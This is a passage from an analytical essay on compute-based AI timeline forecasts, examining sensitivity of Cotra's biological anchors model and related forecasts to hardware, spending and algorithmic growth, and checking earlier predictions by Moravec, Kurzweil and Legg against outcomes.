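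In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defended a more modest use of the model. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. It suggests that, within a century or so, developers will go from having too little compute for a human-sized model to having more than even cautious estimates call for. Daniel Kokotajlo also defended the framework, arguing in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines* that skeptics can put their own beliefs into it. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for example, can raise the requirement and let it fall as fast as data improves.

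That flexibility makes the framework useful for organizing a disagreement, but the framework alone rules out very little. The anchors cover 26 orders of magnitude, which take 76 years to cross at the pace of the hand-worked case. Yudkowsky is right that a range this wide cannot pick out a decade, but his objection is weaker when compute grows quickly. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the same range takes only 26 years to cross, and even a poor estimate of the compute requirement gives a fairly narrow range of dates for as long as that growth lasts.

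### Does the result rest on Moore's law?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepted the anchors for the sake of argument but objected to the model's reliance on the computing trend. As Alexander reports the objection, Cotra's elaborate model adds little to the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If it does continue, developers will eventually have enough compute for almost any method, even one as wasteful as rerunning evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is still useful for calculating when the compute will become available.

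The comparison with a meteor is too generous, since chip progress is much more likely to slow down than a meteor is to strike. How much a slowdown would matter depends on the anchor, and nostalgebraist is right about the evolution anchor. Cotra's median requirement for that anchor falls from 10^41 FLOP to 10^36 by 2100 through better algorithms. With hardware at her ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar and spending at its cap of about $2.2 trillion, a developer could buy 2 × 10^36 FLOP, which is just enough. With 2025 hardware, the same money would buy a million times too little.

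Nearer dates depend less on hardware. In the hand-worked case, freezing hardware prices in 2025 lowers the probability for 2050 from 53% to 28%. Hardware progress is also broader than Moore's law. More efficient transistors account for only a factor of 3 in Cotra's 144-fold gain, about a fifth of it on a logarithmic scale.

The cost of chip factories strengthens the objection. In the comments on an essay about Cotra's report, a reader who works in the industry pointed out that the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. One such factory cost $17 billion in 2020. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world's entire annual output by about 2080, so factory costs must stop growing this fast well before then. Another reader replied that each factory also produces far more than its predecessors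 did, which has kept the cost per chip steady. This has been true so far, but the first reader argued that large factories have low costs because of their size. Manufacturers who could no longer afford a bigger factory would have to find another way to make chips cheaper.

Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was based on a single paper about image classifiers. This turned out to be the more important criticism. Alexander puts her assumed rate at about 30% a year and the actual rate at about 200%.

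### Do the inputs hide too much uncertainty?

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022), Matthew Barnett objected that Cotra gave the compute requirement a full distribution but used single numbers for the rates at which prices, spending and algorithms change. Her final curve therefore leaves out the uncertainty in those rates. Barnett thought that including it would leave people about as unsure of the date as they had been before reading the report. People sometimes mistakenly credit him with nearly the opposite argument, that the compute requirement is too uncertain for hardware details to matter.

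He also considered the 2.5-year halving time too optimistic. He expected prices to keep halving every three to four years or more slowly, and gave only a 20% chance to a lasting return to faster progress. One reader replied that specialized chips, better networks and shorter number formats could make the computing that AI developers buy get cheaper faster than computing in general, at least for several years. The 1.7-year doubling time that Epoch AI finds for AI chips since 2023 supports this reply, but the record is too short to settle a 50-year forecast.

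Adding the missing uncertainty to the hand-worked case barely widens the final curve, because the requirement is already so uncertain. Suppose the halving time of hardware prices could be anywhere from two to four years. Over 25 years, that range gives a gain of between 1.9 and 3.8 orders of magnitude, or about one either side of the middle. A standard deviation of 1 is therefore a generous estimate of the added uncertainty. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding it to the requirement's standard deviation of 4.5 gives a total of 4.6.

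For algorithmic progress, the difference between 30% and 200% a year comes to nine orders of magnitude over 25 years, twice the standard deviation of the requirement. Barnett's objection is therefore strong for algorithms but weak for hardware, the input he criticized most. As another reader told him, a wider distribution puts more probability on both early and late dates, so anyone who accepts his argument should also raise their estimate of the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2030.

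## Testing how far the date moves

Uncertainty about algorithms widens Cotra's forecast much more than uncertainty about hardware prices does. A forecaster can find out which inputs matter in any compute-based forecast by changing one at a time and seeing how many years the date moves. A short formula predicts most of these shifts.

### Each input's share of growth

Orders of magnitude add up when inputs multiply, so the wait is

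years to threshold = gap / (*h* + *s* + *a*)

The gap is the number of orders of magnitude between the effective compute available now and the compute requirement. The letters *h*, *s* and *a* stand for the orders of magnitude that hardware price-performance, spending and algorithms add each year. Round numbers close to recent rates give:

| Input | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Share of growth while spending rises | Share once spending is flat |
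|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance (*h*) | 1.4-fold | 0.15 | 14% | 23% |
| Spending (*s*) | 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 39% | 0% |
| Algorithms (*a*) | 3-fold | 0.48 | 47% | 77% |
| All three | 10.5-fold | 1.02 | 100% | 100% |

Cheaper hardware supplies about a seventh of the growth in effective compute while spending rises. Once spending levels off, that growth slows to 4.2-fold a year, and hardware's share of it rises to about a quarter.

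An input affects the date in proportion to its share. If hardware added 10% more orders of magnitude each year, total growth would be 1.4% faster and the wait about 1.4% shorter. For larger changes, the exact relation is

new wait / old wait = 1 / (1 – share + share × *k*)

where *k* is the input's new growth rate divided by its old one, both in orders of magnitude. If hardware stopped improving, *k* would be zero. The wait would then be a sixth longer with rising spending and almost a third longer with flat spending. Hardware that improved twice as fast would shorten the wait by an eighth with rising spending and by about a fifth with flat spending.

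If compute grows 10.5-fold a year, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only about a year, but an error in a growth rate moves it further the longer the wait. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for example, starts from the 39-minute time horizon of OpenAI's o1 model and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts a one-month horizon eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. The date would be 218 days later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

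### Gaps of 6 and 12 orders of magnitude

Two gaps in compute cover much of the range in published forecasts. Davidson estimated a gap of about six orders of magnitude between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. The middle of Cotra's estimate of the training compute required is about twelve orders of magnitude above what was used for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020.

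Suppose spending grows for *L* years and then stays flat. If the threshold comes after that, the wait is

years to threshold = (gap – *s* × *L*) / (*h* + *a*)

With a gap of 12 and three more years of rising spending, this is (12 – 1.19) / 0.62, or 17.3 years. Repeating the calculation for different rates of hardware progress gives:

| Growth in price-performance per year | Gap of 6, spending keeps rising | Gap of 6, flat after 3 years | Gap of 12, spending keeps rising | Gap of 12, flat after 3 years |
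|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 years | 10.1 years | 13.7 years | 22.7 years |
| 1.3-fold | 6.1 | 8.1 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
| 1.4-fold | 5.9 | 7.7 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 7.4 | 11.4 | 16.5 |
| 2-fold | 5.1 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 13.9 |

Varying the rate within the 1.3- to 1.5-fold range that current data support moves the date by four months if the gap is small and spending keeps rising, and by 1.7 years if the gap is large and spending levels off. A leveling-off in spending matters more, delaying the date by almost two years when the gap is small and by more than five when it is large.

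The same arithmetic makes the problem with short data windows much less serious. On hardware progress alone, a million-fold gap would take 79 years to close with the slowest two-year fit to Epoch AI's chip data and 23 years with the fastest. If spending and algorithms also keep growing at the rates above, those times fall to 6.3 and 5.3 years.

### Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

The Forecasting Research Institute tested Cotra's model with other people's forecasts. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Some questions were close enough to Cotra's inputs for Hadshar and the institute to put the answers into the model. For each of these questions, 31 or 32 superforecasters answered.

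| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (her 2022 figure) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending on the largest run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

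The substitution moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090:

| Inputs | Enough compute by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guesses | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

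The aggressive and conservative rows mark a 90% confidence interval for the group's median forecasts. The range of individual superforecasters' forecasts, which the rows do not show, could be much wider.

Hadshar and the institute found that spending growth made the most difference, followed by the halving time of hardware prices. The simplified version of Cotra's model, with one bell curve for the requirement, shows by how much. The superforecasters' figures imply that the largest training run of 2050 will cost about $300 million, while the simplified case has $510 billion. Their hardware figures imply 5.7 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar in 2050, compared with 4.1 × 10^20. With a 1,000-fold gain from algorithms in every case, the probability that somebody can afford enough compute by 2050 is:

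- 53% with Cotra's hardware and spending
- 45% with the superforecasters' hardware and Cotra's spending
- 26% with Cotra's hardware and the superforecasters' spending
- 20% with the superforecasters' figures for both

The last result equals the full model's, though so exact a match is partly luck.

Algorithmic progress is the only input on which the superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra, but their optimism did little to bring the date forward. When Hadshar and the institute tried a slower rate, the results hardly changed. Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress probably explain this. At a halving time of 1.6 years, a 1,000-fold gain takes only 16 years, and a cap in the middle of her range allows no further gain after that.

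To estimate spending on training runs, Cotra worked backward from what a large company could raise, while many of the superforecasters multiplied the cost of then-current runs by a modest factor. By 2023 the largest run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024.

Part of the difference on hardware comes from the wording of the tournament's question, which was about the launch price of widely used processors. The answers therefore leave out bulk discounts and gains specific to AI, such as shorter number formats. There was also a real disagreement about whether new technologies such as optical computing would keep prices falling in the long run.

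The test measures how the model responds to its inputs, and it is a poor guide to what the superforecasters believed. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of enough compute by 2070. When the institute asked them directly, their median probability of transformative AI by then was 3.75%. That question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a single year, which is a demanding standard, but they also gave artificial general intelligence only a 13% chance by 2070. Most of them probably rejected some other part of Cotra's model, such as her compute requirement, which no tournament question covered. The test is also limited because, with a low enough compute requirement, even the superforecasters' inputs are compatible with transformative AI arriving very soon.

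### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

In 2025, John Crox updated Davidson's model and got a much earlier date. In the original interactive version, AI became able to automate the whole economy in about 2040. The dates in Crox's scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes this result to Epoch AI's figures for growth in effective compute, which were 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson had expected. Faster algorithmic progress, at 3.0-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold, accounts for about three-quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Crox himself gave a wider contrast, about 12-fold growth compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's interactive model. Here algorithms account for only a little over half of the difference, because the model also underestimated growth in physical compute.

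Faster growth was only one of Crox's two changes. He also lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, measured with the algorithms of 2022, and this had the larger effect:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The separate effects of the two changes add up to about 13 years, but making both changes together brings the date forward by only 11 or 12 years. Faster growth in compute saves less time when a lower requirement has already narrowed the gap.

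Crox derived the lower requirement from the AI systems of late 2024. He judged that they could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and estimated that developers had trained them with around 10^27 effective FLOP. On Davidson's curve, going from 2.5% to 100% takes about 200,000 times as much compute.

The 2.5% figure is a judgment based on a benchmark of research engineering and interviews with AI researchers, but it has little effect on the date. If the true share were 1%, the requirement would be about 2.5 times as large, which would take less than five months to make up at 12-fold growth. The date depends more on the shape of Davidson's curve. In Crox's conservative scenario, where 1% and 100% automation are eight orders of magnitude apart instead of six, the requirement rises to 10^35 FLOP. That adds two and a half years if growth stays at 12-fold, and longer if growth slows sharply,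 as Crox assumed.

Hardware prices had little effect on the date. Crox assumed that the computing a dollar buys would improve by 35% a year, the low end of a range from 35% to 60%. Over the factor of 200,000, using the high end instead would bring the threshold forward by about four months. He also tried having worldwide chip spending grow by 40% a year, rather than 19%, after investors recognize AI's value. That also brought rapid AI progress forward by about four months.

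The formula gives a similar picture for Cotra's model. At the rate in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, 3.6-fold a year, growth of 12 orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years. Raising only algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to 3.0-fold a year shortens this to 13 years, and correcting the other inputs as well shortens it to 11.7. Algorithmic progress therefore accounts for about 8.6 of the 9.9 years removed. Counting from 2020, the three dates are about 2042, 2033 and 2032. They are earlier than the dates from Cotra's own model, partly because her model assumes that growth slows over time.

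### Fixed growth rates and overconfidence

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, criticized Cotra's model as overconfident. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes him as saying that the model used "static singular values" for the halving time of compute prices and for algorithmic efficiency, when it should have used distributions that change over time. Barnett had also objected to the single numbers. Hobbhahn's point about change is separate, because a forecaster can be unsure of today's rate and still wrongly assume that it will last.

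In the simplified case, a single probability can obscure how much the result depends on the rate of algorithmic improvement. The probability of enough compute by 2030 is 9% if algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year from 2020, and almost 30% if they improve 3-fold a year. A forecaster who thought the two rates equally likely would average these to get 19%, more than double the 8% in Cotra's model.

Scott Alexander, whose essay quotes Hobbhahn, thinks a formal analysis with distributions might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. It would have done so only if the distribution had been wide enough. Cotra's halving times of 2 to 3.5 years correspond to gains of 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year, so a distribution confined to that range would have missed the 3-fold rate and left the 2030 probability nearly unchanged. Hobbhahn expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but he had two more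 years of data.

His criticism applies less to spending, because Cotra's model already slows spending growth when spending reaches her cap. But the timing of that slowdown still matters, because at the rates in the worked cases, each extra year of rising spending brings the date about 0.64 years closer.

### When funding stops growing

Vladimir Nesov, who wrote the forum post about a slowdown after 2028, estimates that growth in the computing power of the largest systems will fall from about 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold once funding stops rising. On a logarithmic scale, that is 3.7 times slower.

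One reader reached a milder result by starting from the supply of chips. The reader split current growth into:

- 1.35-fold from more computing per unit of chip area
- 1.65-fold from making more AI chips
- 1.5-fold from using a larger share of them in one training run

Together these give about 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure. The reader expected that after a slowdown, chip production would grow 1.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold together, which is faster than Nesov's 1.4-fold. The reader suggested that chip makers' profit margins would fall when demand weakened.

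Nesov replied that lower margins are a one-time gain. He estimated that removing all the avoidable margin would cut the cost of a system by about 60%, which would shorten the 22.5-year wait by 2.8 years. But he accepted that spending would probably not stay flat for two decades. If it grew about 1.1-fold a year, total growth would be 1.54-fold a year, nearly the same as the reader's estimate, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045 instead of 2050. He thought a bust in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base, was more likely than a smooth path. In the worked cases, a one-time halving of spending after it has leveled off adds a delay of about six months, much less than a long period without growth does.

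Another reader asked why price-performance would keep improving. Chip makers pay for research out of sales, and better chips have needed ever more research. If spending on chips stops growing, spending on research probably stops growing too. Nesov had no firm answer and treated the historical rate as a starting point. The objection matters for sensitivity tests because most models vary chip spending and hardware progress separately. Hardware progress could slow just when it becomes a larger share of total growth. With no hardware progress and flat spending after three years, closing the 12-order gap takes 22.7 years instead of 17.3.

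### How a slowdown affects task length

Even 22.7 years could be too short, because the calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues modeled what happens to AI's time horizon if they do not. They start from two relationships:

time horizon = *F*(*A* × *C*)

yearly improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1 – *β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *C* is training compute, *E* is the compute researchers use for experiments, *A* is the efficiency of algorithms, and *F* is an unspecified function. The constant *λ* describes how much experiments help, and *β* describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

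When experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. Algorithms therefore slow down along with compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, it follows that

growth rate of time horizon = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of compute

where *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. Since both the horizon and compute grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that *ε* was constant. They estimate it at about 0.45, which means that doubling training compute alone lengthens the horizon by 37%.

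They then used OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending through 2030. In these forecasts, compute grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. They assumed that the slower rate of 2029–2030 would continue and that FLOP per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018.

With the slowdown, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by only about two years.

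These delays depend on the shape of *F*. The data from the Llama and Qwen models weakly suggest that extra compute lengthens the horizon less at larger scales. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the one-week milestone slipped by seven years instead of two. The forecast is less sensitive to the role of human researchers. In a version where algorithmic progress depends on staff as well as experiments, and staff numbers keep growing while compute slows, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

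The assumption most open to dispute is that AI cannot speed up its own development through software alone. In the model, algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, so AI systems that write code or propose experiments do not speed it up by themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts that compute limits will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms will make up part of the loss. It also describes substantial automation of AI research as likely once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model holds only until any such feedback takes over. The delays are therefore most believable if progress still depends heavily on experiments when funding levels off.

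The dates also rest on the average pace of 2019–2025, when the horizon doubled about every seven months. A faster pace at the start would make both dates earlier, and the slowdown would delay fewer milestones. But if growth in compute fell as sharply as Nesov expects and the horizon's growth slowed in proportion, the doubling time would rise from seven months to about 26.

### When the hardware curve changes the answer

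The worked cases change a great deal under the same proportional rule. Once spending is flat, compute grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve only 1.34-fold, so effective compute grows 1.9-fold instead of 4.2-fold. The gap of 6 orders of magnitude then takes almost 14 years to close, and the gap of 12 orders takes 36.

In this case, all growth after the first three years comes directly or indirectly from better hardware. A forecaster can judge whether the choice of hardware curve matters by comparing its effect with that of a tenfold error in the compute requirement, which is a small error by the standards of Cotra's anchors:

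| Case | Gap of 6: effect of using 1.3-fold instead of 1.5-fold | Gap of 12: same change | Effect of a tenfold higher requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps rising | 4 months | 9 months | 1 year |
| Spending flat after 3 years | 9 months | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |
| Spending flat after 3 years, algorithms slow in proportion | 6 years | 16 years | 3.6 years |

While spending keeps rising, the choice of hardware curve hardly matters, and algorithmic progress and the compute requirement deserve more of a forecaster's attention. When spending is flat but algorithms keep improving, the choice matters mainly if the curves differ widely. If spending is flat and algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, the difference between 30% and 50% annual growth in price-performance can determine whether a forecast falls in the 2050s or the 2070s.

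This is also why the argument over Kurzweil's curves mattered much more for the forecasts of its time. If only hardware improves, closing a million-fold gap takes 22 years at the 1.1-year doubling time of memory bits shipped and 40 years at the two-year doubling time of transistors per processor. If price-performance doubled at those two rates today, with spending and algorithms growing as in the worked cases, the waits would be 5.2 and 5.9 years.

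The curve matters again for forecasters who expect the threshold to come well after funding levels off. They should give a separate date for each plausible rate of hardware progress, and say whether each date assumes that algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. With a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, the answers range from about 11 years to more than 45, so averaging them into one date would hide the disagreement.

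## Checking earlier forecasts against what happened

Some of the forecasters who extended hardware curves decades ago gave dates that have now arrived. There are two things to check: whether computers reached the predicted speed at the predicted price, and whether the AI that the forecaster expected from such computers appeared. The best-known early forecasts came from Moravec, from Kurzweil and from Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind:

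| Forecast | Computing needed to match a brain | Assumed growth | Hardware date | AI date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | Doubling about every 1.5 years | $10 million machine before 2010, $1,000 machine by 2030 | Within 50 years |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Doubling every year | $1,000 machine in the 2020s | By 2050 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | Doubling about every year, and speeding up | Supercomputer by about 2010, personal computer by about 2020 | By the end of the 2020s |
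| Legg, 2009 | No figure | Supercomputers keep improving at roughly their past pace | Fastest machine at 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 | 2028 on average |

The 1.5 years in the first row follows from Moravec's two hardware dates, which imply a 10,000-fold fall in price over 20 years.

### How much computing a brain does

Moravec started with the retina, which researchers understood better than most nervous tissue. A human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions per second.

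Moravec scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain in two ways. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he compared their numbers of neurons and arrived at 10^13 operations per second, which he equated in *The Universal Robot* with ten thousand Cray-2 supercomputers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he instead compared their volumes; the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 operations per second. He wrote in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he changed methods because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

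Hans Moravec checked his estimate of the human brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that share, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

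Kurzweil's estimate was 100 times higher, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he also expected faster growth. He thought price-performance was doubling about every year and that the pace would keep rising, because a larger computer industry spends more on research.

### What $1,000 buys now

Both men used $1,000 as the price of a personal machine. Moravec chose it because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay that checks Kurzweil's forecasts, puts his curve at about 10^16 operations per second for $1,000 in 2023. The chip prices and speeds from earlier sections give much lower figures:

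| Hardware and price | Number format | Peak operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600, $270 in 2023 | 32 bits | 8 × 10^13 | 130-fold |
| Nvidia B300, $43,000 in 2025 | 16 bits | 6 × 10^13 | 170-fold |
| Average AI chip sold at the end of 2025 | 16 bits | 9 × 10^13 | 110-fold |
| The same average, if 4-bit operations run four times as fast | 4 bits | 3.6 × 10^14 | 28-fold |

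The figures fall short of the curve under any reasonable choice of price or number format. Using the speed Nvidia advertises for models with half their parameters set to zero would double the last figure, but it would still be 14 times too low. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would raise each figure by about two-thirds, but these prices cover only the chip, and a complete computer costs more. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that Kurzweil's own data, in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, also fall short by two orders of magnitude, and that the new book makes no numerical predictions about price-performance.

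If price-performance grows 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, $1,000 will buy 10^16 16-bit operations per second between 2037 and 2043, around two decades later than Kurzweil expected. On his curve, $1,000 also buys 10^26 operations per second by the mid-2040s. With growth of 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, it will buy between 10^16 and 2 × 10^17 in 2045, at least 500 million times fewer.

Moravec's forecast was much more accurate. A thousand dollars in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in 2025 dollars, which buys hardware that performs between 1.2 × 10^14 and 1.8 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. That is just above his threshold and falls in the decade he named. The comparison is loose because he counted instructions on ordinary computers and had a whole machine in mind.

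Moravec's forecast depended heavily on the growth rate. In *Rise of the Robots*, he mentions a new $1,600 Apple laptop that executed more than 500 million instructions per second, or about 300 million per $1,000. Reaching 10^14 per $1,000 from there takes 18.3 doublings. Counting from 1999, capacity would reach that level in 2017 if it doubled every year, 2026 if it doubled every 18 months and 2036 if it doubled every two years. He had seen the doubling time shrink from two years to one and thought it might shrink further. It lengthened instead, but his forecast date was late enough to allow for that.

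He also expected new components, such as single-electron transistors, to replace conventional ones. Instead, the cost was brought down by graphics processors, which use ordinary transistors to do many simple calculations at once.

### Forecasts for supercomputers

Forecasts for the largest machines were mostly close. Moravec's 1988 forecast of a $10 million machine with 10^13 operations per second came true by 2004, when Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and exceeded that speed on a benchmark. Kurzweil's forecast that supercomputers would reach 10^16 operations per second by about 2010 was probably a year or two early, since Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, described a machine of 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s as still more than a year away.

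In 2009, Legg predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list in 2020 reached a little over 4 × 10^17, and the first to pass 10^18 appeared in 2022, about two years later than he predicted.

Legg also expected 10^20 FLOP/s before 2030, and whether that has happened yet depends on the number format. The TOP500 benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, and its top system in 2025 was still below 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. In 16-bit numbers, xAI's Colossus had a peak of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s early that year. Legg was extrapolating from benchmark scores, so the 64-bit figure is the fair test of his forecast, although the 16-bit figure matters more for AI.

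### Forecasts of FLOP per dollar

Cotra's model uses the cost of computation in a training run, not the speed of a $1,000 machine. In 2022 she forecast 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar for 2025, which is 5.4 times the median superforecaster's forecast of 7 × 10^17 for 2024.

Much of the gap arises because the superforecasters used retail prices, while Cotra assumed bulk prices two to three times lower. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute think this explains most of the difference. On a logarithmic scale, it explains between 41% and 65%, and the one-year difference in dates explains another 16% at Cotra's rate of progress. The remaining factor of 1.4 to 2.1 may come partly from old data, since some participants unknowingly predicted future prices that were higher than current ones.

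To score the forecasts, chip prices have to be converted into the cost of a calculation:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s per dollar × seconds of use × utilization

If a chip runs continuously for four years, it is in use for 1.26 × 10^8 seconds. Applying this to the data from earlier sections gives:

| Hardware | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | FLOP per dollar at one-third utilization | FLOP per dollar at one-half utilization |
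|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, early 2023 | 3.5 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 2.2 × 10^18 |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 2.9 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^18 |
| Average AI chip, end of 2025 | 9 × 10^10 | 3.8 × 10^18 | 5.7 × 10^18 |

At the one-half utilization Cotra assumed, her forecast was about twice the value for Colossus and two-thirds of the value for chips sold at the end of 2025. The rows for average chips leave out servers, buildings and electricity. If these double the cost, the newest figure falls to 2.8 × 10^18. Her forecast was therefore right to within about a factor of two.

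The superforecasters' figure was too low by a factor of roughly two to three for a large buyer in 2024. If retail customers paid two to three times as much as large buyers, the forecast was about right for the tournament's question.

In 2023, Hadshar and the institute judged the forecasts more harshly. They reported that Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar had already passed both forecasts and lay outside the superforecasters' 90% confidence interval. The assessments can differ because the conversion relies on assumptions. For example, assuming that the same chips run for six years instead of four would raise every figure in the table by half.

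If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, it covers the 5.4-fold gap between the two forecasts in only about nine months. The rates of improvement matter more over the long run. So far, Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years and the superforecasters' 4.1 years both look too long compared with the 1.7 years in the AI-chip data since 2023, but three years of data are too few to settle forecasts that extend to 2050 and beyond.

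### Did the expected AI follow?

Computing has reached Moravec's $1,000 threshold, but the humanlike robot has not arrived. This is consistent with his forecast, which put suitable hardware in the 2020s and the robot later. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robot brains running at 10^14 instructions per second to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050. His 1988 book mentions human equivalence in 40 years, but readers still disagree about whether that meant computers as powerful as a brain or machines as intelligent as a person.

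Moravec's economic argument has proved less accurate. He thought nobody would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person when millions of people were available. But a company can train a model once and sell its services to millions of customers, so developers now build machines that cost billions of dollars. Moravec partly foresaw this, because he expected robot makers to train programs on large factory computers and then copy them into many robots. He suggested that the factory computer might be 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's. For a robot with 10^14 operations per second, that would be 10^17, and Colossus is about 2,000 times more powerful than that.

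Kurzweil separated hardware from software more explicitly. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, which is still ahead, he expected a computer to pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person.

Legg's forecast depended less on hardware. In 2009 he wrote that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level artificial general intelligence, 2028 as the average, and 2018 to 2036 as a 90% range.

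At the end of 2011, Legg added a shorter-term forecast that a "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years. He expected it to have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and to be able to solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, separate systems could do most of these things, but no well-known system combined them all. DeepMind's Gato, which came out in 2022, handled text, images, video games and robot control in a single model, but it did not process sound. Legg's forecast was therefore somewhat early, though probably by only a few years.

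### A skeptical case based on running costs

Skeptics have also made forecasts that depend on computing costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the probability at 0.4%. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than a human would cost, and that companies have deployed on a large scale. They listed ten necessary conditions, including new algorithms, cheap robots and no war that derails progress. They estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied the results.

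The lowest of the ten probabilities, 16%, was for the cost of running such an AI falling below $25 an hour. It rests on three estimates:

- The brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, and there is an 80% chance that AI will need an amount within four orders of magnitude of that.
- Hardware in 2023 was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain.
- Hardware will improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years.

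Hardware would then still be three orders of magnitude short, so the AI would have to run on a thousandth of a brain's computing. If the logarithm of the requirement follows a normal distribution, an 80% chance of being within four orders of magnitude of the median implies a standard deviation of 3.1 orders. The chance of the requirement being at least three orders below the median is then 17%, almost exactly their figure.

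The estimate of hardware progress has held up fairly well. It put the gain at two orders of magnitude in 15 years, or 1.36-fold a year, which is within the range that current data support. If the 1.49-fold rate since 2023 continued for 15 years, the gain would be 2.6 orders of magnitude instead of two. That would raise the 17% to 22%, and the overall probability from 0.4% to just under 0.6%.

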